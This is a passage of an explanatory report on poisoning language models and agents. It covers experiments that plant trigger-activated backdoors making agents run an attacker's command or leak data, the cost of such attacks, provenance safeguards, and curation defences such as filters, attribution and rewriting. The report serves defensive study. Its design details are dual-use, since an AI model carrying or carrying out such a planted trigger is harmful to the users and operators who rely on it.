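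They compared two ways of writing the poison. A demonstration is a fake conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. A statement is ordinary prose, such as a changelog or forum answer, that presents the link between trigger and command as a fact. Statements need no chat format, so a filter for chat transcripts would miss them.

The team also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was an ordinary string that already occurs in the victim's work, in this case any file path containing a particular company's name, so the user's own request could activate the backdoor. Removing such paths from the input would also stop the agent from doing legitimate work.

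For each prompt, the researchers collected 32 answers and counted a success if at least one contained the attacker's command. These are the results after all post-training:

| Trigger | Poison design | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary path | Statements | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary path | Demonstrations | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | Statements | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
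| Rare string | Demonstrations | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Statements worked far better than demonstrations. The researchers suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a learned response, but clean training on tool use contains nothing to correct a false "fact" about what a path requires.

This backdoor persisted through post-training. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate with the ordinary path was 30.2 percent after pretraining. It rose to 92.0 percent after clean supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model the chat format it needed to act on what it had already learned. The rate was 91.3 percent after preference tuning and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. The attack had no noticeable effect on ordinary capability, and the clean models never produced the command.

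Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries produces the command makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is on a single try. On single tries, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command 50.9 percent of the time when the trigger was the ordinary path and 1.8 percent when it was the rare string. The researchers defend the broader measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, but repeated tries on the same prompt are not independent. If every rare-string prompt had a 1.8 percent chance per try, at least one of 32 tries would succeed for about 44 percent of prompts. The measured figure was 10.5 percent, because the backdoor worked repeatedly on a few prompts and almost never on the rest.

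The prompts also differed, so the trigger alone may not explain the gap between 92.7 and 10.5 percent. The prompts with ordinary paths were requests to set up software or servers, and some asked for a remote script, so a download command was a more natural answer to them. The researchers tested the rare string on unrelated tasks and excluded requests to download or install anything. The poisoned models almost never produced the command when the rare string was removed from these tasks. But the researchers reported no similar control using setup requests with other companies' paths, so the ordinary-string trigger may be less precise than it looks.

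Attack success increased with model size in the main experiments, although it varied widely between random seeds. With the ordinary path, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 percent. Some of the smaller experiments showed the opposite. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, attack success was 20.8 percent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model. The larger model was also trained on 2.5 times as much data, and each figure comes from a single run, so this result doesn't overturn the general trend, but it is a reason not to extend the trend to models hundreds of times larger.

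### What the attack would cost

In these experiments, a poison share of 0.0005 percent corresponded to 2,500 documents. The main experiments used a share 200 times as high:

0.1 ÷ 0.0005 = 200

200 × 2,500 = 500,000 documents, of about 200 tokens each

Fine-tuning attacks have needed far fewer examples. Making a model switch to German took 50 to 90 examples, and Boisvert and colleagues used 100 recordings to train a customer-service agent to leak data. Zhan and colleagues used 2,345 poisoned examples to make a coding agent upload credentials. The pretraining attack used about 200 to 10,000 times as many examples as these attacks.

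The comparison may overstate how many documents a pretraining attack needs, because 500,000 was the most the team used, not the minimum that works. For the ordinary path at 4 billion parameters, they tested only 250 documents, which had no effect, and 500,000, so the number needed could be anywhere in between. With the rare string, 2,500 documents produced the command on 1.4 percent of prompts over 32 tries, but 50,000 produced it on only 0.8 percent, so chance clearly played a large part at these levels.

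Most fine-tuning studies also test a backdoor right after it is planted, whereas this one had to survive three further stages before it was tested. Zhan and colleagues' ordinary backdoor, for instance, mostly faded under further clean training, so an attacker who wanted it to last would have needed more examples or a better design.

The number of documents an attack needs is a poor measure of the work involved. A language model can easily write 500,000 short documents, as one did for this experiment, but placing them is difficult. At the 0.13 percent rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try almost 400 million pages to get that many comments into a dataset. An attacker could publish whole pages instead, but the Anthropic team added its documents to a corpus that others had already filtered, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have passed the filters.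 A hundred fine-tuning examples are also easy to write, but they may be impossible to deliver without a job at the right contractor.

It is also unclear how the number of poisoned documents an attack needs changes with the size of the dataset. For Olmo 3, which trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, 500,000 documents would still be enough if that number is constant, but the attacker would have to place about 30 million of the same length if the attack needs a constant share of the data.

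### Who can write to fine-tuning data?

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* assumes that an outside attacker can reach only the web text used in pretraining, because post-training data is "usually privately curated and safe". Zhang and colleagues likewise consider attacks on post-training less practical because developers often check that data by hand.

He and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in a position paper on why poisoning is harder than most experiments suggest. They note that large developers rarely disclose their training data, even when they release the weights, so an attacker doesn't know what to target. Using Meta's Llama models as an example, they describe how developers remove unsafe and low-quality web text and supervise the people who write and rank post-training examples. Datasets for adapting a model to one task usually come from the users themselves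 and are small enough to check. In most published attacks, researchers assume that the attacker can change some of the data. He and colleagues do not conclude that poisoning is harmless, but they want researchers to show how an attacker would gain access, and they suggest web crawling and agents' stored memories as realistic targets.

This is a fair criticism of the research, but it is less convincing as reassurance. The paper relies on developers' descriptions of their procedures and does not test whether those procedures catch poisoned examples, which ordinary filters and reviews can miss. Souly and colleagues note that developers often obtain fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, although they say there is less research on how practical this would be.

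Some post-training data is public. The supposedly safe data in the October 2026 experiment consisted largely of datasets that other people had published, including general instructions, coding examples and safety preferences. The researchers had no reason to suspect these datasets, but a developer who builds a model this way has to trust every publisher.

For most developers, far more people can write to the web pages used in pretraining than to the fine-tuning dataset. Whether fine-tuning data is checked less carefully than web data varies by organisation. A dataset written in-house by three employees is probably better protected than any web page, but a set of agent recordings downloaded from a stranger may have had no security review.

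### Do most organisations only fine-tune?

Given the cost figures earlier in this report, most organisations that train language models very likely only fine-tune existing ones. This increases the number of possible victims without making any one of them easier to attack. It also gives attackers a reason to target the base models that many organisations share.

The number of organisations that fine-tune through a hosted service may also be falling. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on May 7, 2026. Since July 2, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days have been unable to start new training jobs, and the remaining customers will lose this option on January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4.1 will happen on January 14, 2027. OpenAI doesn't present the change as a security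 measure in its notice, but the change will close the service that Souly and colleagues used to backdoor GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Some of those customers may switch to open models that they train themselves. Others may rely on prompts alone, so they have no fine-tuning data of their own to poison but still depend on the developer's.

### The answer for three kinds of organisation

For a frontier developer, fine-tuning is probably not the main attack surface when the attacker is a stranger. Anyone can publish on the web, and at least one harmful behaviour planted there can survive a full sequence of post-training in a small model. Fine-tuning data is the greater worry when the attacker is a contractor, a data supplier or a contributor to a public dataset the developer uses, because a few hundred examples could be enough.

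The case against the web route is that nobody has yet demonstrated the whole attack. Graf and colleagues traced poison from a web page into a dataset, but the preferences they planted mostly faded after fine-tuning. The Anthropic team planted a backdoor that lasted, but they skipped the crawling and filtering. They also did not test how the backdoor would be affected by the stage of carefully selected text that many developers add at the end of pretraining. A developer with limited resources would still be unwise to protect only its post-training data.

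The usual view, that fine-tuning is the main attack surface, is closer to the truth for a firm adapting an open model. The firm's training is often the last the model will get, so no later training weakens the poison, and each example has a large influence. If the firm downloads or buys its examples, its two main exposures are that data and the model or adapter it starts from. If its own staff wrote all the examples, the starting model is the larger risk, because the firm can read a few thousand examples but not the data behind someone else's weights.

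For a provider of fine-tuning as a service, fine-tuning is the main attack surface almost by definition, because customers choose the training data. *Antibody* (2026), which proposes a defence for such services, defines the attack surface as the dataset the user submits and assumes that the provider controls everything else about the training. In *Surgery* (2026), the provider also hosts the finished model and is fully responsible for its safety. Both studies allow for harmful examples mixed with useful ones, and *Surgery* assumes that the provider can't separate them. That assumption is pessimistic, because a provider can at least screen uploads for obviously harmful text, but it might be justified for a backdoor made of innocent-looking examples.

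The attacker in this setting is often the customer, but a customer may also unknowingly upload data that someone else has tampered with. Either way, the damage normally stays within that customer's model, though it could spread if the provider later used the uploaded data to train a shared model.

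## Provenance: knowing where fine-tuning data came from

A firm that adapts an open model usually relies on examples or weights that someone else supplied. Provenance is a checkable record of where data came from, who changed it and when. It can prevent some kinds of poisoning, such as when someone swaps a file after a review. More often, it helps a developer find the source of a problem that has already appeared.

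### What a provenance record contains

Suppose the bank from the earlier example hires a contractor to prepare customer conversations for fine-tuning. The record for one conversation might look like this:

| Entry | Example | How the bank checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | A 256-bit number calculated from the text | Recalculate it and compare |
| Source | Customer chat from 3 March | Look it up in the bank's own chat system |
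| Contributor | A named employee of the contractor | Verify that employee's digital signature |
| Changes | Customer's name removed | Compare the versions before and after |
| Reviewer | A second employee | Verify the reviewer's signature |
| Dataset version | Version 14 | Compare the hash of the whole dataset |

A cryptographic hash identifies a file by its contents. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single comma changes the result. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the hash of the bank's copy matches the expected one, the bank has the same file that was originally hashed. But the bank must get the expected hash from somewhere the attacker can't change it, because an attacker who can replace both a file and the hash published beside it can make the replacement pass the check.

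Digital signatures help establish who supplied a file. Each contributor keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. Software uses the private key and the file's hash to produce a signature, which anyone with the public key can check. A valid signature means that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. That person may not be the contributor named in the record, because keys can leak.

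A versioned dataset keeps its earlier states instead of overwriting them. To protect this history, each entry in the log can include the hash of the one before it:

r_i = H(entry_i ‖ r_{i−1})

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If someone edits entry 200 in a log of 10,000, every value from r_200 onwards changes. A computer can recalculate all of them almost instantly, so the chain alone doesn't prevent tampering. Other people can detect the edit if they hold a signed copy of the original final value, because it will no longer match the one in the log.

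*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with five other agencies from the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends a signed, append-only log of this kind. The agencies want the original data to be signed, and anyone who later revises it to sign their revision. They accept that developers sometimes have to delete old material, which is hard to reconcile with an append-only log. One compromise would be to delete the text but keep its hash and the reason for the deletion.

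Contributor identities and review protect a dataset less well than the cryptography does because they depend on people. On a public platform that asks only for an email address, a contributor's name may show little more than that two submissions came from the same account. Review before merging, a practice borrowed from programming, requires a second person to approve each change before it enters the dataset. That person can read a training example but can't see what a model will learn from it, whereas a programmer reviewing code can work out what it will do, at least in principle.

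A bill of materials lists everything that went into a product. For a fine-tuned model, it would list the base model, any adapters, each dataset version, and the training code and settings, with a hash for each. If a supplier later admits that one dataset version was poisoned, a bank can quickly find every model trained on it. But the bill of materials is only the developer's statement. To verify that a set of weights came from the listed data, someone would have to repeat the training. This is practical for a small adapter, but the bank can't repeat the pretraining of someone else's base model.

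### One poisoned conversation in the pipeline

Suppose an attacker wants to add a conversation in which the assistant approves an unjustified refund after the customer uses an odd phrase. The contributor signs each conversation, a second person reviews it, and the bank adds it to version 14 and signs the whole dataset. The training software checks that signature before every run. The result depends on how the conversation gets in:

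| Route | What the checks find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger submits it | No signature from an approved contributor | Stopped |
| Someone alters the file on its way to the bank | The contributor's signature no longer matches | Stopped |
| Someone with stolen cloud credentials edits version 14 | The bank's signature no longer matches | Stopped before training |
| An employee of the contractor writes it, and the reviewer misses it | Nothing wrong | Enters, but traceable to the employee |
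| An employee copies it in good faith from a public dataset | Nothing wrong | Enters, traceable if the employee recorded the source |
| The attacker signs it with an employee's stolen key | Nothing wrong | Enters, and the record names the wrong person |

In the case of the stolen cloud credentials, the NSA and its partners advise developers to stop the training run if the signature check fails and then audit the whole database. The check works only if the bank keeps its signing key outside the cloud account that holds the data. Otherwise, the thief can sign the altered version too.

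The same backdoor could also come from the base model. The bank can check the file's hash to confirm that it downloaded what the publisher released, but the hash will also match if the publisher planted the backdoor. The bank's data records won't show the backdoor either.

If a poisoned conversation gets in, the bank can start tracing it only after someone has noticed the behaviour and linked it to an example, perhaps by searching the data for the odd phrase. If that example came from an employee who supplied 400 of the 10,000 conversations, the bank can discard those 400 instead of rereading all 10,000, then fine-tune the original base model again. But if the attacker spread 50 poisoned conversations over 50 accounts, finding one account would not identify the other 49.

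Supplier records could also help a developer measure a planted bias, which requires a comparison model trained without the poison. A developer who knows which supplier provided each example can leave out one supplier at a time and compare the resulting models. With eight suppliers, this takes eight extra fine-tuning runs, which may be practical with adapters. This method could still miss a weak bias, because two runs on the same data also differ somewhat. It could also miss a bias that several suppliers had copied from the same source.

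### When a dataset is a list of links

Some datasets contain web addresses instead of files, usually because the collection is too large to host or because of privacy or copyright. For an image dataset, the maintainer publishes a list of image addresses, each paired with a caption. Users download the images from the original websites, perhaps years after the maintainer looked at them.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed with ten image datasets that an attacker can exploit the delay between when a maintainer lists links to images and when a user downloads them. If the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy the name and put new images at the old addresses. The buyer can't change the captions or add links to the list, but everyone who downloads the dataset from then on will receive the buyer's images. Carlini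 and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different data under the same link.

For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of the images in each dataset. Older datasets were more exposed. Expired domains held 6.5 percent of the images in PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, and about 1 percent of those in Conceptual Captions (CC3M), from 2018. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1 percent of it for less than $1,000, because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect the links and some domains had already expired.

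To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought several expired domains and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60 percent of the time.

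A search of two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images found only one. It belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements, so the search found no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

Hashes prevent split-view poisoning. The maintainer calculates h_i = H(x_i) for each original image x_i and publishes it with the link. The downloader fetches whatever is at the address now, x′_i, and keeps it only if

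H(x′_i) = h_i

The disadvantage is that harmless changes fail the check as well. Carlini and colleagues measured the loss on CC3M, for which they had the original images from 2018:

| CC3M images | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online with a matching hash | 1.1 million |

The check would therefore discard 1.8 million of the 2.9 million available images, or 62 percent. Nearly all of those had probably changed for ordinary reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. A perceptual hash, which gives similar images similar values, would keep more of them. But an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash, so this method gives little protection.

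For most text fine-tuning, checking hashes shouldn't require discarding any data, because the publisher usually hosts the files directly and they don't change unless someone edits them. The more likely mistake is to review one version of a dataset and then train on whichever version is latest. A developer can avoid this by recording the exact version and its hash during the review, and checking both before training.

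A hash also can't protect data from changes made before it was calculated. If an attacker had timed a malicious Wikipedia edit as described earlier, the site's regular copy would contain the edit and still match its hash. Carlini and colleagues suggest holding each copy back for a while and applying corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. They estimate that on the English Wikipedia, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50 to 90 percent. A fine-tuning project that accepts public contributions could add a similar delay, but the delay would help only if people looked for bad contributions during that time.

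### What a signature does not prove

A valid signature identifies the key that signed the data and shows that nobody has changed the data since, but not that the data is harmless. The contractor's employee in the table above could sign every poisoned conversation, and every signature check would succeed.

An honest signer can also sign poisoned data. In Boisvert and colleagues' environment poisoning, a teacher agent visited a web page with hidden instructions and obeyed them. A contractor could truthfully sign a recording of that visit as the unaltered output of a particular model on a particular website. A record of every page the teacher visited would help an investigator later, but it would not make the recording safe to train on.

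*AI Data Security* acknowledges this limit when discussing content credentials, which are signed information about who made a media file and how. It quotes a statement that such information alone doesn't allow anyone to determine whether the content is "true". It also calls for suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free from known compromised data, but a supplier who has never looked for poison could honestly do so.

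Signatures also don't stop a dishonest maintainer from giving different customers different versions, each with a valid signature. Carlini and colleagues propose a public log of what a maintainer has released, modelled on the logs used to detect fraudulent website certificates. Customers could then check that they had all received the same data, but they would still have to decide whether it was safe.

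### What official texts ask for

In their 2025 taxonomy of attacks for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues treat provenance as one defence among several. For data downloaded from the web, they advise the provider to publish hashes and the downloader to check them. They recommend provenance and integrity records for datasets that developers have already cleaned. But they warn that finding poisoned data in a large training corpus "may be very difficult", and advise developers to treat models as untrusted parts of a system and limit the harm their output can do. For the bank, this could mean requiring a person to approve large refunds even if all the data records are in order.

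The guidance from the NSA and its partners is much more detailed about records, and it explicitly covers data for fine-tuning and learning from human feedback. Besides the signed log, it calls for hashes on all raw data and for signatures that resist attacks by quantum computers. It advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they can't check it properly.

Some of its other advice looks unreliable for backdoors. It suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues suggest that extra clean data may barely weaken a backdoor and can even strengthen it. The guidance also treats abrupt changes in performance as a likely sign of an attack, but a well-made backdoor leaves ordinary performance almost unchanged.

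In the EU AI Act, the main rules on training data apply to high-risk systems, those that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. A system that judges loan applications would probably be high-risk, while the bank's refund assistant probably would not. Under the European Commission's July 2026 text of *Article 10*, developers of high-risk systems must have suitable practices for managing their data, including its origin, labelling and cleaning. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The article doesn't mention hashes or signatures, so a written list of sources might be enough.

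Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as the text stood in April 2026, developers of high-risk systems must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or pre-trained components. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model would have to consider both. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report by the European Commission's researchers on the original proposal for the law, interprets the requirement as applying to the whole system. Safeguards outside the model, such as the approval step for large refunds, could therefore count towards meeting it.

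Providers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to inform the firms that build on those models. The European Commission's text of Annex XII requires the information to include, where applicable, the "type and provenance of data and curation methodologies". A general description would probably satisfy this requirement but would not let a customer check any particular example. The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempts free and open-source models from this duty unless they pose systemic risk, so a firm that adapts an open model may receive none of this information.

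China has a national standard for this data, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), which has a separate chapter on fine-tuning. Developers are to attach source information to their data, including web addresses and the names of datasets and organisations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*. A related standard from the same agency, *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), covers how annotators are trained in security, assigned tasks and managed.

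These records may serve purposes other than stopping attackers. In its introduction to *Cybersecurity Technology*, its translation of the draft standard, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that the standard's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. The final version may differ from the draft.

Few of these texts bind anyone yet:

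| Text | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy | Voluntary guidance |
| NSA and partners' guidance | Recommendations |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Not yet in application; start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system |
| EU AI Act, information for firms that build on general-purpose models | In application since 2 August 2025 |
| China's standard on training data | In force since 1 November 2025, but a recommended standard |

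The European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems lawfully on the market before the rules apply won't have to meet them unless their design changes significantly. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the duty to inform firms that build on general-purpose models has applied for over a year.

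The Chinese standard may have more influence than its recommended status suggests. A companion standard supports the registration and testing of AI services that can shape public opinion, and it refers their developers to the data standard. A company that wants to register such a service therefore has a reason to follow both. But in its introduction to a translation of the companion standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), CSET doubts that the standard's stricter measures are enforceable, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

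None of these texts currently requires an ordinary firm to keep a signed record of its fine-tuning data.

### How many developers use these records

The best available figures are from 2023 and concern image datasets. Of the ten that Carlini and colleagues originally studied, only PubFig and FaceScrub, two old collections of faces, came with cryptographic hashes of the images. Most people who downloaded them probably never used the hashes. Only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check the hashes. FaceScrub's script did so by default, but PubFig's required the user to run a second program.

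After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the datasets added hashes. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, which had made about three-quarters of the requests they logged, but they did not report how many users turned it on. Three large datasets published after the first version of their study still had no hashes.

There seem to be no comparable figures for text fine-tuning datasets, signed revisions or bills of materials. Most leading developers keep their training data private, so customers can't tell whether these developers keep such records or check them before training.

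## Curation: finding and neutralising poisoned examples

Curation means selecting, filtering or rewriting examples before training. Provenance records can show who supplied an example, but someone still has to decide whether it is safe to train on. Some of the methods below trace a fault in a trained model back to the examples that caused it, so that the developer can remove them and retrain.

### What a filter leaves behind

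Suppose 250 of 100,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned. A filter catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good examples.

| | Before filtering | Flagged | Left in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| Good examples | 99,750 | about 998 | about 98,752 |

Fewer than one in five of the flagged examples are poisoned, so anyone checking them by hand would mostly read good data. If the developer deletes all the flagged examples, the poisoned share of the data falls from 0.25 percent to about 0.025 percent.

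The success of a backdoor depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, so this filter helps less than it appears to. Under the equation that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama results, 250 poisoned examples in a dataset of this size give an attack success rate of 86 percent, and the remaining 25 still give about 66 percent. A filter that caught 96 percent would leave 10 examples and a success rate of about 7 percent. If the equation is roughly right, removing the last few poisoned examples matters more than removing the first 225. The same filter would do much better against the credential theft that Pallakonda and colleagues planted, which always failed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

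An attacker who expects such a filter can also add ten times as many examples, which would leave 250 in the data.

### Duplicates and outliers

The filters that need the least computation compare examples with one another. A duplicate filter measures how much text two examples share, for instance by dividing the number of distinct words that appear in both by the number that appear in at least one. If a question of 60 different words and its poisoned copy differ only by a three-word trigger, they share 60 of 63 words, or 95 percent. The filter would catch an attacker who pasted the trigger into copied examples, as Boisvert and colleagues did with their web recordings. It works only if the attacker reuses text, and an attacker can easily use a language model to reword thousands of examples.

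Outlier filters assume that poisoned examples are a minority and look different from the rest. Some count words and flag examples containing words that are much rarer in a trusted dataset. Others turn each example into a numerical vector and look for small clusters or extreme values. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) tested a word-count filter on a known backdoor dataset whose trigger was an odd word. The filter caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. This kind of filter has much less to detect when the trigger is a topic or an emotional tone.

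### Judging examples with another model

A developer can also ask a language model whether each example looks harmful, which works well when the harm is plain from the text. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) mixed equal amounts of good and dangerous advice and scored it with WildGuard, a model that classifies harmful text. Given one good and one dangerous example at random, WildGuard scored the dangerous one as more harmful 99.98 percent of the time.

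The method relies on the judge being able to recognise harm in the dataset at hand. The guardrail models that Boisvert and colleagues tried mostly missed poisoned agent recordings, where the harm was one extra action in an otherwise normal task. Draganov and colleagues helped their judge by having it read 1,000 examples and name any suspicious themes, then remove the examples that matched. It caught every example of the odd-word backdoor, but it also wrongly flagged 7.8 percent of a clean dataset, which would mean losing about 7,800 good examples in the case above.

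When told exactly which attack to look for, the judge also caught all the biographical details that gave a model Hitler's persona, and it flagged only 0.07 percent of the clean data. A developer would rarely know this in practice. Examples that are harmless individually can be harmful together, so a judge that reads them one at a time may approve them all.

### Tracing a behaviour to its examples

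Training data attribution starts from something the model does and estimates how much each training example contributed to it. The best-known method uses influence functions:

influence of z on φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here φ measures the behaviour, such as how likely the model is to give a harmful answer, ℓ(z) is the training loss on example z, and ∇ marks a gradient. An example scores highly if lowering its loss moves the weights in a direction that strengthens the behaviour. The matrix H describes how steeply the total loss rises when the weights change, and including it corrects for how tightly the rest of the data constrains each weight. The number of entries in H is the square of the number of weights, so researchers can only approximate it.

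Paulo and colleagues tested the scores by removing examples and retraining, with 12 runs for each filter. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the data left this rate almost unchanged. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to nearly 55 percent.

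The scores are therefore informative, but removing examples based on them did not repair the model. The remaining examples were all still bad advice, and a random 5 percent of the original set, about 295 examples, was enough to produce roughly the full effect. Scores also worked best on the model that had produced them, so a developer can't simply reuse a list of bad examples from someone else's model.

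The main limitation of attribution is that someone must already have seen the behaviour. A developer who doesn't know that the model recommends one insurer has no φ to trace. The method is more useful after an incident, when it could narrow 100,000 examples to a few hundred for a person to read.

It is also slow. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds in *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026). At that speed, 100,000 would take about 32 hours.

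### Predicting a change of character

Developers can screen data before training using persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or flattery. Software can find this direction from a written description of the trait, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training.

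To screen an example, the developer compares the training answer y with the answer y′ that the model would have given anyway:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

The vector v is the trait's direction, and a(x, y) is the model's internal activity on prompt x with answer y. If the training answer measures 3.0 along the "malice" direction and the model's own answer measures 0.5, the score is the difference, 2.5, so training on this example would probably push the model towards malice. An unpleasant answer that the model would have given anyway scores near zero, because training on it would change little.

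Kowal and colleagues show that the persona score is a simplified form of an influence function. Computing it took only 142 seconds per 1,000 examples. They tested several methods on datasets in which half of the examples contained bad medical advice, insecure code or other faults. Removing the highest-scoring examples and training again substantially reduced the unwanted trait in every setting. The persona score did about as well as full influence functions in many tests, although a slower method that combined the two did best.

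The method assumes that the developer has thought of the right trait and that training will move the model along that trait's direction. The second assumption sometimes fails. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that LoRA training on insecure code moved a 32-billion-parameter model along a misaligned-persona direction, while training all the weights on the same data did not. A screening score could therefore be more reliable for one training method than for another.

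In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the first assumption. They break a model's activity on each answer in a preference dataset into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Statistical tests then identify the features that distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones, and a person decides which of these the model should learn. When they applied this method to the public preference data behind Olmo 3, they found that training on the data made a model easier to talk into giving harmful answers, although nobody is known to have poisoned it.

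The researchers also planted traits such as overconfidence and formality by altering 5 percent of the fine-tuning and preference data. Several ways of correcting the training greatly reduced these traits. Deleting the affected words was less reliable for broad traits, probably because a trait like overconfidence is spread over a whole answer. However, the researchers already knew which trait they had planted, so the test measured how well they could suppress it, not whether they would have found it.

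### Rewriting every example

A developer who can't tell which examples are poisoned could rewrite all of them. Halloran and Bhatt have a language model do this before fine-tuning. For each training example, software finds the three most similar texts in a collection of harmless ones. The language model receives these as samples of safe phrasing, with an instruction to remove any malicious content, and writes a replacement. The replacement is meant to omit both the trigger and the harmful response while keeping the useful content.

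The tests covered five existing backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The running times below are for one attack on the largest model and include the time to test it.

| Defence | Average attack success rate | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting with harmless samples | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting with the instruction alone | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
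| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0% | 6.4 minutes |
| CleanGen, which checks words as the model writes | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |
| CROW, which changes the training method | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |

Rewriting with samples increased the total time by 38.5 percent. The rewriting itself took 1.13 minutes for 800 examples on one graphics processor, so 100,000 similar examples would take about 2.4 hours. The rewriter could produce at most 256 tokens per example, and long chains of reasoning would take much longer.

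The defence also helped against poison without a trigger. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 2 percent of which were answers to harmful requests, raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmful test requests from 2.1 percent to 72.0 percent. With rewriting, compliance rose to only 33.4 percent. Plain paraphrasing gave no protection on this model, so the protection seems to have come from the safety instruction and the samples.

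Even after rewriting, nearly a third of triggered requests succeeded on average. Half of the 800 examples in the backdoor test were poisoned, and rewriting might do better against a more realistic share. But the poisoned examples also contained openly harmful text, which a rewriter could recognise and tone down. It would find nothing malicious to remove in subtler poison, such as a polite recommendation of one airline.

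Rewriting did not meaningfully lower average scores on seven general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure whether a model would still learn a bank's refund rules from the bank's conversations if another model had reworded those conversations, so a developer would have to test that separately.

### Adding triggers and then breaking them

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, take the opposite approach and add more poisoned examples. Their method, MB-Defense, relies on the idea that a model may learn to treat all triggers alike, as unusual inputs that require an unusual response. If so, training the model to ignore triggers the defender knows might also make it ignore unknown ones.

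In the first stage, the developer plants four harmless backdoors during ordinary fine-tuning. Each pairs a short meaningless string with a sequence of random words and takes up 1 percent of the data. In the second stage, the developer trains the model further on 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand, and minimises

L = −log p(y | x) − λ · log σ( p(y | x_d) / p(y_d | x_d) )

Here x is a normal request, y is its normal answer, x_d is the same request with a defensive trigger, and y_d is the matching nonsense. The first term keeps the model answering ordinary requests. The second, weighted by λ = 0.1, rewards it for preferring the normal answer even when a defensive trigger is present.

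Kim and Lee poisoned 20 percent of a 52,000-example dataset to make models either respond rudely or refuse to answer. Their four triggers were a rare string, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure and a writing style.

| Model and planted behaviour | No defence | 128 clean examples only | MB-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, rudeness | 84–96% | 2–95% | 0–1% |
| Llama 2 7B, refusal | 87–88% | 51–88% | 2–4% |
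| Qwen3-8B, rudeness | 49–88% | 7–80% | 0–1% |
| Qwen3-8B, refusal | 36–89% | 1–87% | 0–2% |

These success rates are much lower than those with rewriting, although the two studies used different attacks and definitions of success. The second stage took less than an hour on four A100 processors, after five to eight hours of ordinary fine-tuning.

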